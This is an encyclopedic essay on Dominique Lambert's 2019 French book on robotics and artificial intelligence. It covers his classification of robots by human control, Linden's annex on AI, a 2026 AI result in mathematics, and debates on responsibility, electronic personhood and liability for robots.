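# Dominique Lambert's "La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle" (2019)

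## The book, its author and its reception

*La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle* ("Robotics and Artificial Intelligence") is a short book in French by the Belgian physicist and philosopher Dominique Lambert. Éditions jésuites, a Jesuit press in Brussels and Paris, published it in 2019 as number 100 in "Que penser de…?" ("What to think of…?"), a series that offers general readers a Christian view of current questions. Lambert asks what separates a human being from a machine, a question he wants answered before people hand over actions and decisions to robots and artificial intelligence (AI), in civilian life or in war. Much of his earlier work on robots concerned war, including a report on autonomous weapons he wrote for a Catholic foundation in Geneva two years before the book.

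### Lambert and the road to the book

Lambert, born in Namur in 1960, holds doctorates in physics (1988) and philosophy (1996) from the Université catholique de Louvain. He became a full professor in the faculties of sciences and letters at the University of Namur, a Jesuit university. Historians of science know him for *Un atome d'univers* (2000), the first detailed biography of Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and physicist who proposed an early form of the Big Bang theory. He has also written a good deal about how science and theology relate. The Royal Academy of Belgium elected him a member in 2005, and King Philippe made him a baron in 2016.

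Lambert's interest in robots predates the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 he published an essay whose title is a question about whether we should free ourselves from fragility, and whose subtitle refers to the questions raised by "a robotisation of human activities". The essay appeared in a volume based on a 2011 conference on human fragility at the European Parliament. If the title is a fair guide, Lambert first considered robots as part of the wider question of whether human limits are a defect for technology to repair.

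The weapons debate opened in Geneva in May 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty prohibits or restricts conventional weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, such as blinding lasers. Its member states began to discuss whether to add lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, support for "meaningful human control" took shape at the first two informal meetings of experts, in May 2014 and April 2015. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records a third meeting in April 2016 under the German ambassador Michael Biontino.

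In 2016 the states also agreed to replace these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which was still at work ten years later. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* announced sessions for March and for August and September 2026. In March, Al-Monitor's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed, says chair* (2026) reported that 128 states would discuss a non-binding text before the group's mandate expired in September. They could adopt it only by consensus, and if adopted it would only prepare for negotiations on actual rules.

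The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, keeps a permanent mission to the UN in Geneva and spoke at these meetings from the start. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the experts on 13 May 2014 that he was concerned about the "dehumanization of warfare" (Vatican Radio, *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014).

Lambert also supervised a doctoral thesis at Namur with the French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier. Namur and Paris-Sorbonne awarded the doctorate for it on 19 January 2016. *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* surveys military robots, and the programmes meant to make them more autonomous, up to 2015. It also examines whether a robot can be a moral agent, and what technical, legal and ethical obstacles an attempt to build one would meet, above all in an army. That question is close to the starting point of Lambert's book, because if a machine could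 truly be responsible for its acts, delegating to it would be far less troubling and most of the case for keeping people in charge would need rethinking.

Lambert published his own long treatment the following year in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a volume that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2017) edited for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation. He wrote all three studies in its first part. The first and main one, "The Humanization of Robots: Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Ethics" (the 2017 report, for short), defines autonomous weapons and sets out the ethical case against the least controllable of them. The second deals with "augmented" soldiers, whose bodies or minds technology has enhanced. The third is a brief plea for an ethic of responsible people who know their own limitations. The second part of the volume reprints four texts on autonomous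 weapons that the Holy See presented to the CCW meetings between 2014 and 2016.

The available evidence gives no ground for describing Lambert as one of the Holy See's diplomats or official advisers in Geneva, although two members of its mission there, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, wrote the volume's editorial. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi credit Lambert, at each of his three studies, only as a professor at Namur and a member of the Royal Academy. The Holy See's statements carry the names of Tomasi, his successor Ivan Jurkovič, or the mission as a body. Lambert's known Vatican post is in Rome, as a consultant to the Pontifical Council for Culture. He may still have advised the mission informally or sat on a delegation, since a by-line would not record either. The lists of delegates to the meetings could show whether he was a delegate.

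Lambert's ideas reached the mission. The editorial uses his classification of machines as controlled, supervised, autonomous or innovative, and it follows his reasoning closely. It is harder to tell how far his ideas spread from there. The editorial ends by warning that autonomous machines lead "imperceptibly to dehumanization" and weaken human fraternity. Judging by the passage in Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018), Archbishop Jurkovič used almost the same sentence before the CCW's expert group on 9 April 2018. But the mission's staff had signed the editorial, so he may simply have been reusing his own office's text. In November 2018, Jurkovič called on the CCW states to prohibit autonomous weapons outright, as Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reported.

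Lambert's two 2019 publications on AI, this book and a three-page article, were for quite different audiences. He wrote the article, *L'intelligence artificielle*, with Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo for the French defence magazine *DSI*, and in it they asked whether AI is a new challenge for ethics.

### Number 100 of "Que penser de…?"

The Jesuit priest Charles Delhez founded the series in 1989. Each volume addresses a current religious, spiritual or social question in accessible language, presenting facts from the sciences and then a theological analysis, so that readers can form their own judgement. Jesuits.eu (2019), the website of the Jesuits in Europe, lists earlier volumes on transhumanism, the Turin Shroud, palliative care, depression, astrology and Jehovah's Witnesses, and announces others on animals and angels. Robotics fits the series as another subject on which an ordinary Catholic reader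 might want guidance. Specialists in AI ethics would not be the book's most likely readers, and it makes sense to judge it as an introductory guide.

Jesuits.eu calls the book a booklet, without giving a page count or a list of chapters, and Lambert himself calls it a "modest work". It has at least two annexes. In the second, *Qu'est-ce que l'intelligence artificielle offre aujourd'hui ?*, Isabelle Linden (2019), a computer scientist at Namur, explains in plain terms how AI techniques work and what they may and may not achieve. Lambert is not a computer scientist, which may be why he left this part to a colleague.

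The division of labour also fits the aims Lambert sets out in the two-page introduction to *Robotica e intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of the book. He writes that the book only outlines the main features of robotics and artificial intelligence and the reasons people adopt them, and is not an introduction to the technologies or their history. It then turns to the problems they raise, which he groups as epistemological (about knowledge and thought), ethical, and anthropological (about what a human being is). According to the publisher's summary, the book also covers legal questions and works from examples.

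In the introduction, Lambert grants that AI and robotics are extraordinarily efficient, but he worries that this efficiency fascinates people until they stop thinking critically about it. Technologies that help people and add to their well-being can also enslave them, deepen social and economic inequality or unsettle relations between states. He concludes that nobody should accept a transfer of power to "intelligent" systems or "autonomous" machines (the quotation marks are his) without first asking how a human being differs from a machine. This leads him to a much older question, "What is man?", which he divides into what is specific to human action, to human thought and to human being.

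In deciding what to delegate to machines, Lambert puts the philosophical question of how they differ from people ahead of results. He does not deny that it matters whether a machine drives or diagnoses more safely than a person. But a reader who thinks only performance counts will want to know why the difference between person and machine should bear on, say, a parking assistant, and Lambert does not explain this in the introduction. He also insists there that the question must be addressed, without saying how much delegation the difference would rule out.

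Lambert rejects both technophobia, the fear of technology, which he says would be "disastrous for humanity", and technolatry, the uncritical worship of technology, which he says would risk enslaving it. Many writers on AI claim a similar middle position, which by itself commits them to little. Lambert gives it some content by naming the standards that development should meet: the depth and dignity of the human person, the common good, and a lasting peace. Because the last two concern societies and states rather than the individual, Lambert is already asking in the introduction for more than a code of conduct for the users of machines.

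### Reception

The Jesuits marked the series' thirtieth anniversary with a conference on the new volume's theme at the Forum Saint-Michel in Brussels on 24 October 2019. Jesuits.eu gives the occasion and place but does not describe the discussion. Because the event celebrated the publisher's own series, it is evidence of promotion more than of outside interest.

The only documented review is independent of the publisher. It is a three-page piece titled *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) in the French-language journal *Nova & Vetera*, volume 95, issue 2. The library record classifies the review under Christianity and science, anthropology, and the ethics of science, but includes neither the reviewer's name nor the verdict. It is unclear whether larger Catholic journals such as *Études* or the *Nouvelle revue théologique* also reviewed the book, or how the Belgian Catholic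 press received it.

Queriniana, a Catholic publisher in Brescia, has issued an Italian translation of the book. Its sample pages give neither a year nor a translator's name, so it is uncertain how long after the French edition the translation appeared. A translation costs money, so at least one theological publisher outside the French-speaking world must have expected the book to find readers.

Later citations of the book are scarce, and the clearest references to Lambert in church documents are to his earlier work. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences in the European Union, cites the 2017 volume in the first footnote of its paper *Robotisation of Life* and two of Lambert's essays on fragility in the second. COMECE, too, concludes that the new technologies should be neither accepted without qualification nor rejected outright. But the paper dates from January 2019 and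 does not cite the book.

Linden's annex became a much longer article in the *Revue d'éthique et de théologie morale*, *Entre rêves et illusions… l'Intelligence Artificielle en questions* (Linden, 2020), which repeats several passages almost word for word. When Lambert next had an obvious chance to refer readers to the book, in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (Lambert, 2022), a paper on the French army's website, he referred them instead to *Robotisation des armées* (2020), which he had written with four co-authors. That was surely the more useful reference for soldiers, so the omission proves little.

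More recently, the French edition of the Catholic review *Communio* devoted its September and October 2025 issue to AI. In its editorial, *Mettre l'Intelligence Artificielle à sa juste place*, Fermanian and Rak take up nearly the same question as Lambert, what is proper to human intelligence. They answer it with the medieval distinction between reason and intellect, a 2025 Vatican note on AI and an old essay by Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. They do not mention Lambert. A six-page editorial mostly introduces its issue's articles and cannot cite everyone, but the omission is still notable in a French-language Catholic review covering the book's own subject six years later. The evidence here shows that the book had a reviewer and a foreign publisher, but not that it influenced anybody.

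### The available text and the 2017 report

Three portions of the book are freely available online: the introduction in Italian, Linden's annex in French, and the publisher's summary. Only the introduction is in Lambert's own voice, and in it he raises his questions without working out the answers. The 2017 report is the fullest openly available source for the reasoning behind his answers.

In *The Humanization of Robots*, Lambert already insists on the difference between human and machine, but warns that "we must not be technophobic". He cites an aircraft that takes over from a pilot who has collapsed, and welcomes robots that explore places in space that people cannot reach. Autonomy itself troubles him less than how people use it and for what ends. *From Ethics of Robotics to Ethics of Robots*, an undated lecture for doctoral students in Paris, follows a similar path from the definition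 of a robot, through human-machine interaction, to theories of responsibility and a proposed guideline. This was evidently his settled way of thinking, and it would be odd if he had dropped it for the book.

However, Lambert wrote the 2017 report about weapons, for a publication meant to inform a debate among diplomats and soldiers, while he wrote the book for the general public. The report is therefore a poor guide to how the book treats social inequality, which Lambert lists among the dangers in the introduction. He may also have changed his mind on particular points between 2017 and 2019. An argument that appears only in the report is good evidence of what Lambert thought, but weaker evidence of what he put in the book.

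## What Lambert means by a robot, autonomy and artificial intelligence

Lambert's working definitions come from the 2017 report, where he defines a robot as a system with three interdependent parts: sensors that collect information about an environment, processors that organise the information with AI programs, and effectors that act on the environment. He adds that the system must be able to operate at least partly without a human intermediary. In his undated Paris lecture, he defines a robot more briefly as a machine that senses, thinks and acts.

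Lambert counts as robots both physical machines that move on land, in the air or under water, and electronic robots, or bots, that work inside computer networks. His civilian example of a bot is a trading program that makes huge numbers of financial transactions without a human operator. He also assumes that people can normally recover a physical robot after its mission, and so he excludes cruise missiles. This is an odd place to draw the line, because a drone built to crash into its target cannot be recovered either, and it may well choose the target itself. The later parts of his scheme do not depend on this condition.

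The difference between automated and autonomous systems matters much more. An automated system, such as a thermostat, works without supervision, but people know exactly what it will do because it has one programmed response to each identified stimulus. An autonomous system is always unpredictable to some degree. Lambert compares it to a tossed coin, which everyone knows will land heads or tails without knowing which comes next.

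With an automated machine, people know which behaviour will follow each stimulus. With an autonomous machine of the coin-toss kind, they know every behaviour it could show, and perhaps the probability of each, but not which one will occur. With the machines Lambert calls innovative, they do not know the set of possible behaviours.

Under this definition, autonomy depends on what people can foresee. A chess program with fixed code and no randomness always answers the same position with the same move, so it is as strictly determined as the thermostat. But its opponent cannot predict the move, and usually its programmer cannot either, although both could list the legal ones, so the program is autonomous by Lambert's definition. Philosophers who reserve the word for beings that set their own ends will find this definition too weak, but it lets people ask who can foresee a machine's acts without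 first deciding whether the machine has a will.

### The table and the four types

Lambert takes the many rankings of machines by degree of autonomy in the literature as a sign that the word "autonomy" has no single meaning. His classification starts from four processes in which a person may take part: programming the machine, piloting it, supervising the piloting when the machine pilots itself, and guiding its learning, if it learns. A person "in the loop" keeps full and permanent control. A person "on the loop" has partial, indirect or intermittent control, and a person "out of the loop" has given up control, except perhaps over the programming or learning. In the table, "yes" means that a person takes part in the process, and "no" means that nobody does, for a time or permanently.

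| Position of the human | Supervision of programming | Piloting | Supervision of piloting | Supervision of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No | No | Yes or no |

Because some cells are marked "yes or no", the second and third rows cover four cases each. With the single case in the first row, that makes nine.

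The first row is the *controlled* robot. The second row is the *supervised* robot, which pilots itself while a person watches and can step in. Supervision is strong if people also control the programming and the learning, and weak in the other three cases. The third row is the *autonomous* robot, whose piloting nobody can intervene in. It is weakly autonomous if people still control its programming and learning, and strongly autonomous otherwise. Strong supervision therefore means more human control, while strong autonomy means less. A robot is *innovative* whenever people have lost control of its programming or its learning, which covers six of the nine cases, three supervised and three autonomous.

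The innovative type therefore overlaps with two of the others, and an innovative robot may still have a human supervisor who is ready to stop it. The editorial in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume describes innovative armed robots much more narrowly, as machines that lack human supervision of programming, piloting and learning all at once.

Lambert also uses "autonomous" in two senses. In the coin-toss sense, a robot is autonomous if it "chooses" its own actions, so a supervised robot counts too. In the table, a robot is autonomous only when nobody can correct those choices as it makes them.

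### A drone and a care robot

Lambert puts most of the aerial drones in use in 2017 in the first row. Such a drone has the three parts of a robot: cameras, an onboard computer, and motors and control surfaces. Engineers fixed its program, and the pilot who flies it from the ground also supervises it. If the drone does not learn, the last column raises no difficulty, so the answers are all "yes" and the drone is controlled.

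But a machine under full and permanent human control hardly meets the condition that a robot can work partly without a human intermediary. The condition probably concerns what the machine is able to do. If a remotely piloted drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself, it becomes weakly autonomous, because nobody is piloting or supervising it, but it still follows an unchanged program written by people. If that program also fixes the exact route home, the drone is only automated. The types describe a machine in a particular mode of use, so one machine may belong to different types at different times.

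One example is a robot that helps an elderly person at home by fetching objects and giving reminders about medicine, and that adapts to the person's habits. It moves by itself, so the answer under piloting is "no". A nurse follows it on a screen and can stop it, so the answer under supervision of piloting is "yes", and the robot belongs in the second row. The manufacturer controls the program. If the manufacturer also checks each change the robot learns before the robot acts on it, the robot is strongly supervised. If the robot goes on learning from the household unchecked, it is weakly supervised and therefore innovative, even with the nurse at the screen. Without the nurse, it would be strongly autonomous and still innovative.

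For robots in medicine and personal assistance, Lambert also asks whether the machine can store and pass on private information, and whether it should be allowed to. The table leaves this question out, but he considers it crucial for innovative machines. A care robot that learns a person's habits must keep some record of them, so this useful feature also puts the person's privacy at risk. Lambert wants a ban on armed innovative machines but does not reject civilian ones.

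### Control without knowledge

Lambert argues that losing control of a robot's programming or learning means "an immediate loss of knowledge of all possible behaviors". His scheme also has to assume the converse, that people who keep this control know everything the robot might do, at least as a set of probabilities. Without that assumption, strongly supervised and weakly autonomous robots could fall into the innovative class.

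The converse is doubtful for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts using examples. Its developers may choose every example, define what counts as success, and freeze the weights when training ends. They would earn a "yes" for both programming and learning. In her 2020 article, Linden points out that a network trained this way computes a fixed function, giving the same answer each time for the same input. But she also reports that a sticker on a refrigerator can lead a network to classify the refrigerator as a toaster, and that a change too slight for the human eye can lead it to classify a bus as an ostrich. She adds that deep networks are too large and complex for people to interpret.

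A defender of Lambert could reply that the developers did know the range of behaviour, because the network had a fixed list of labels, including "toaster" and "ostrich", just as a coin has two faces. This works for a program that only prints labels. However, people also know how often a coin lands heads, whereas developers know a network's error rate only for images like the ones they tested, and the sticker produces a different kind of image. If a car then steers by the label, developers need to know whether the car will stop for a child, and they cannot predict that from the list of labels. A chatbot's possible outputs are all texts up to a certain length, and knowing that range is useless for supervising it.

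Lambert's two tests for an innovative robot can give different results. A carefully trained network fails the first, because people supervised its learning, but passes the second, because they cannot usefully say what it might do. I would not defend the scheme by insisting on the first test, because Lambert worries about machines that act beyond what a responsible authority has foreseen. But if foresight is the criterion, much of today's AI is innovative, even if its developers were careful.

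The 2017 report contains a partial remedy. Lambert notes that people can limit a machine from outside, by fixing the area in which it operates or providing for an automatic stop. Such limits work even if nobody understands the program. Lambert still held in 2022, in a text written for the French army after the book appeared, that constraints must bound an autonomous system's behaviour. But he also warned that when large numbers of machines interact, feedback can amplify small disturbances and produce collective behaviour that nobody predicted. The 2017 table does not cover this danger because it classifies robots one at a time.

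### Linden's account of AI

In the book's second annex, on the technology itself, Linden divides AI techniques into two families, statistical and symbolic. Statistical methods, which include neural networks, learn from large collections of examples to reproduce the most frequent behaviour. Using data on thousands of customers, a statistical program can estimate the probability that a particular customer will buy a product, but it gives very little information about the reasons for its estimate.

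Symbolic methods apply logic to explicit descriptions of a problem. In the imperative kind, a programmer gives the machine a procedure, much as an adult teaches a child to calculate. In the declarative kind, the programmer describes how things are related and then asks a question, such as which trains and buses to take to arrive somewhere by 8.30. For Linden, the great advantage of these methods is that the machine can give its reasoning with its answer, so people have an objective basis for trusting it.

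Linden explains in the 2020 article that, despite this advantage, symbolic methods disappointed in translation, speech recognition and image analysis, because nobody could describe those tasks precisely enough in symbols. Statistical methods did better, so people came to rely on machines whose results are hard to explain.

Linden then turns to what machines could ever do. The British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of instructions. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any machine can compute. The thesis is unproven, but nobody has found a counterexample, and computer scientists generally accept it. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance of them. The standard example is the halting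 problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The halting problem is also relevant to Lambert's table, since it shows that someone with complete control of a hand-written program may still not know what it will do.

Linden infers from the thesis that machines built with current technology will show only computable behaviour. She seriously doubts that they could be conscious or feel emotions, because nobody has yet expressed these in material terms, let alone computable ones. This cautious argument rests on present ignorance, and it would be weaker if a computable theory of emotion appeared. The thesis would separate people from machines only if human thought went beyond what is computable, and Linden does not claim this. She writes that intelligence has limits "whether human or artificial".

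Linden makes a much bolder claim about the machines of 2019. She writes that their answers may surprise us but come from a predefined and limited range, and that the machines do not innovate, invent, or behave in ways nobody designed them to. In 2020 she softened this a little, saying that machines do not "really" innovate. She also judged that the AI of the time could not carry out exploratory inquiry, the search for unexpected elements and suspicious coincidences.

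Linden's vocabulary differs from Lambert's here. In the 2017 report, Lambert grants that machines can innovate but denies that they are creative. He says that data mining and deep learning already use some of the techniques involved in innovation. A reader of both the report and the annex could easily see a contradiction, but the two mostly just use one word differently.

### The unit distance problem

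Mathematics is a good test of Linden's statement because people can check a result whatever they think of its source. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

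The proof starts by treating the points of the old grid as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. Some fractions made from them, such as (3 + 4*i*)/5, lie exactly one unit from zero. Adding such a fraction to a point of a fine enough grid gives another grid point one unit away, so more of these fractions mean more pairs of points one unit apart. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems, called number fields, and let their degree (roughly, their number of dimensions) grow without limit. If the fields are well chosen, the number of unit-length elements grows exponentially with the degree, fast enough for the pairs to outnumber the points by a fixed power. Projecting the points back onto the plane gives the arrangement.

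Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory and identify the growing degree as a new element. They also quote written reasoning in which the model suggested that the enormous degree of certain configurations might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This looks very much like the exploratory inquiry that Linden thought out of reach.

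It also complicates her contrast between black boxes and explanations. The model was statistical, yet it produced a proof that people could examine step by step. The proof justifies the result but doesn't explain how the network arrived at it. For instance, Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model used a slightly more awkward construction than necessary.

Whether the model invented anything is disputed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The tools already existed, though their use on this problem appears to be new. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted also thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. But the number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted by OpenAI,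 credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

Shankar has the stronger argument. If using known tools in an unexpected place is not invention, then few mathematicians have invented anything. A later experiment also makes it less likely that the solution was a lucky accident. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system that coordinates many AI agents, worked on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it independently arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution. This was an easier test than the original because the system's developers chose the problem knowing that AI had already solved it.

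Linden's statement no longer describes AI, although a result from 2026 cannot show that she was wrong about the machines of 2019. OpenAI's model was a general-purpose system that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Its range of responses was "predefined" only in the trivial sense that every response was a text. The Church-Turing thesis never ruled out such a result, since searching for proofs is a computable task.

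### Dubarle, innovation and creation

Lambert's own distinction is harder to test. He takes it from Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican priest and philosopher who asked in a 1950 article whether thinking machines exist. Lambert quotes two of Dubarle's arguments. First, a mind must conceive the machine before it exists and give it its powers and rules, so the machine "thinks" only because of a human thought outside it. Second, human thought can always open a wider framework of possibilities than the one it was given, while a machine has symbolic power "only through delegation".

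On this basis Lambert distinguishes innovating from creating. A machine innovates when it generates new information, objects or processes, but always by following rules, including rules for changing its own program. A person creates by stepping back from the existing framework and breaking its rules or inventing others. He argues that breaking a rule in this way requires understanding what the rule means, and that a program lacks the semantic capacity to do this. He does not base this argument on the known limits of formal systems, some of which he thinks new kinds of machine might overcome.

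These passages come from the 2017 report, but the book evidently also discusses creativity. Linden cites the book for the idea that the greatest fruitfulness can come from creativity and the "non-standard".

Dubarle's argument from origins is the weaker of the two, because parents and teachers come before a child's thoughts but don't think them. The argument also fits trained networks badly, since their developers design the training and then must experiment to find out what abilities it has produced.

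The argument about frameworks goes deeper, but it has a problem with what counts as following a rule. When a machine changes its approach, Lambert can always point to a higher rule that governed the change. Someone who believes that the human brain obeys physical laws can say the same about a person. To answer this, Lambert needs to show that no such rules govern human thought at any level, and the fact that people are inventive does not show that.

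For Lambert, no test that a machine passed could count against the distinction. Even a machine that passed every test would have shown only that it imitates human beings, because "to imitate is not to identify". This applies to Turing's test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being. It also applies to a newer variant that Linden mentions, the "gift test", which measures whether a machine can go on pleasing someone over time.

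This is coherent as a point about what a machine is. A perfect simulation of a storm leaves the floor dry, and a program that talks convincingly about grief may feel nothing. But the model could not have imitated a human disproof of Erdős's conjecture, because none existed. A valid proof is a proof no matter who or what produced it, just as a pocket calculator really adds rather than imitating addition.

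Lambert could answer that people still supplied the meaning. Researchers chose to try the model on Erdős's problems, and mathematicians worked out what its answer implied for their field. OpenAI says that people choose the problems that matter and interpret the results. But a machine might also come to choose good problems, and by Lambert's rule that would be another imitation.

By his rule, no performance by a machine can count against human uniqueness. It follows that no failure by a machine can count for it, yet Lambert does appeal to such failures. He writes that a person "always" keeps a kind of lead over the machine. If this is a claim about results, it has become hard to defend, at least in mathematics, where a machine settled a question that people had failed to answer for 80 years. Lambert can still defend it as a claim about understanding and freedom, but he then needs an account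 of what it is to understand a rule or to be responsible for an act.

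## Responsibility, moral judgement and human dignity

In the 2017 report, Lambert had already worked towards an answer to the book's question about human action, thought and being. Most of what he says there about responsibility applies to any machine, not only weapons.

Lambert describes the human person as a being who reveals himself in conscious, voluntary acts, bears responsibility for them, lives in relationship with others, and can feel compassion and forgive. From this he derives a test for any technology, which he calls the principle of "anthropological non-contradiction". A technology developed to serve human beings must not also diminish them in body, mind or relationships. A home robot that relieves an old man's loneliness would fail the test if his children stopped visiting because he had it.

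The test gives the idea of dignity some practical use, but people disagree about what diminishes a person. A lift, for example, spares people the stairs but also weakens their legs. Lambert's argument about responsibility is more definite.

### Why only a person can be responsible

Lambert holds that a responsible agent must be the "source and principle" of an act and be able to answer for it. The first condition comes from Aristotle, who held that a voluntary act originates in the person who does it. When a care robot drops a patient, its motors cause the fall, but for Lambert the act began with the people who built the robot, set its task and put it in the room. He says less about the second condition. In ordinary life, someone who answers for an act gives reasons for it, accepts blame and makes amends.

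Lambert also quotes Immanuel Kant, who defined a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to them, and a thing as something that lacks freedom and so can't have actions imputed to it. Lambert's argument therefore depends mainly on freedom. His shorter argument, that a machine is "only a complex set of circuits", is weaker, because a materialist could call the brain a complex set of cells, and by the same reasoning nobody would be responsible for anything.

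The Kantian argument depends on an account of freedom, and philosophers disagree about what freedom is. Some think a person can be free even if physical causes determine every act, provided the person can recognise reasons and act on them. A sufficiently capable machine might be free by that standard, and Lambert would then have to show that it only appeared to recognise reasons.

Lambert's conclusion can be defended more modestly, without relying on free will. Today's robots own nothing, lose nothing when punished and cannot make amends, so blaming the robot leaves the victim with no one who can provide redress.

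### How responsibility gets lost

Lambert grants that in principle a person who commits a crime through an intermediary, human or mechanical, remains fully responsible. In practice, he argues, complex machinery can help the people in charge escape conviction, because they can blame a malfunction, ask for one expert report after another, and draw out the trial. He cites the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, who observed that as responsibility extends to more and more distant effects, it becomes so dilute that nobody can identify who caused the harm. Lambert thinks that each machine between a decision and its result dilutes responsibility further.

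He also cites the French computer scientist Gilles Dowek, who wrote about accidents with self-driving cars. The law assigns responsibility to individuals, but connected devices form a continuum in which it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. People who would like to hold the robot itself responsible face the same difficulty, because they must first say which robot they mean.

The Belgian jurist Yves Poullet (2021) gives the example of a surgical robot in *Le robot face à son juge*. An association of surgeons may supply its data, a university may choose the medical indicators, a software company may write the basic algorithm, and an integrator may adapt the system for the surgeon who uses it. If the data come from American clinics and European patients differ from the patients treated there, the robot may injure someone even though every part works as its maker intended.

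In Lambert's examples, a guilty person hides behind the machine, whereas in Poullet's, nobody need be hiding and each contributor may have done a reasonable job. Better records help against concealment. In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, the European Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording their operations and the logic behind their decisions. Such a robot could leave better evidence than a human employee does. But even a perfect record does not settle who should pay when many people have each contributed a little to an accident.

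### Electronic persons and compensation

Members of the European Parliament thought existing law worked well enough when someone could trace the damage to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. They doubted it would cover robots that learn from their own experience and act in ways nobody foresaw. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

Members asked the Commission to study several remedies. One was compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have limited liability, and a public register would link each robot to its fund. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

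Lambert calls electronic personality a legal fiction that hides the people who made the decisions. He thinks the confusion of things with persons endangers the foundation of law. He quotes an April 2017 submission by COMECE, the EU bishops' body, which argued that "Freedom is more than autonomy" and that responsibility requires freedom.

One could reply that companies are legal persons too, and nobody thinks a company has a conscience. COMECE answered in its 2019 paper that a company always has natural persons acting behind it. But a robot's fund would also have people behind it, and the Parliament wanted the register to name them. COMECE also argued that robot personality conflicts with Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. This is unconvincing, because granting legal personality to companies did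 not take that right from anyone.

Lambert's worry about concealment applies better to limited liability. A manufacturer that could cap its losses by paying into a fund would have less reason to make its robots safe.

COMECE also overstated the Parliament's position when it wrote that the Parliament had recommended electronic personality. The Parliament had listed it last among the options for the Commission to consider, and had said that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also wanted the trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's capacity to learn. Lambert more accurately described the proposal as one to study the possibility of electronic personality.

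COMECE believed that existing rules on defective products and on things in a person's care already offered workable solutions. Poullet found problems with both. Under the Belgian rule on things in a person's care, the keeper pays for damage caused by a defect in the thing, but the victim must prove that it was abnormal for its kind. With a new type of robot, there may be no normal behaviour for comparison. The keeper is also usually the owner, whom reformers often want to relieve of liability.

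Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the producer pays instead. But a robot may have many producers, and a producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, or that nobody could have detected it with the knowledge of the time. Both defences are easier to use if the robot learned the harmful behaviour after it was sold.

Even so, Poullet does not favour electronic personality. He thinks it only moves the problem, because someone must still provide the money for the robot to pay with. He mentions another possibility, a fund, financed by companies in the market, that would pay victims first.

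Lambert tends to treat compensation and blame as one question, which makes him suspicious of compensation funds. A fund could pay an injured patient quickly while a court investigated, more slowly, whether anyone had been negligent. It would not let anyone escape responsibility, provided that contributors gained no immunity.

Poullet's view of fault is close to Lambert's. A user cannot escape liability by saying that he did not fully control the robot, since that is why he should have watched it. Poullet cites a Dutch court in Utrecht, which ruled that the person in the driver's seat of a Tesla, not the autopilot, was responsible for driving and therefore was not allowed to use a mobile phone.

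### Ethics by algorithm

Engineers who accept that people remain responsible might still try to build machines that behave well. In the 2017 report, Lambert doubts that they can do this by programming ethics. A program can apply an ethics only if someone has quantified its basic concepts, and he thinks utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest balance of well-being over suffering, is the only real candidate. He cites the Belgian AI specialist Hugues Bersini, who also thinks algorithmic decisions will usually favour utilitarian ethics, because software has to compare options by effects it can count.

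Lambert considers the numbers used to weigh consequences arbitrary, because somebody must put a value on a life, decide how far into the future to count consequences, and choose an acceptable level of risk. A model may estimate that a robot will let one patient in a thousand fall, but the hospital must still decide whether to accept that risk. Some optimisation problems also have no algorithmic solution, so a program might be unable to find the best action even if people agreed on the numbers.

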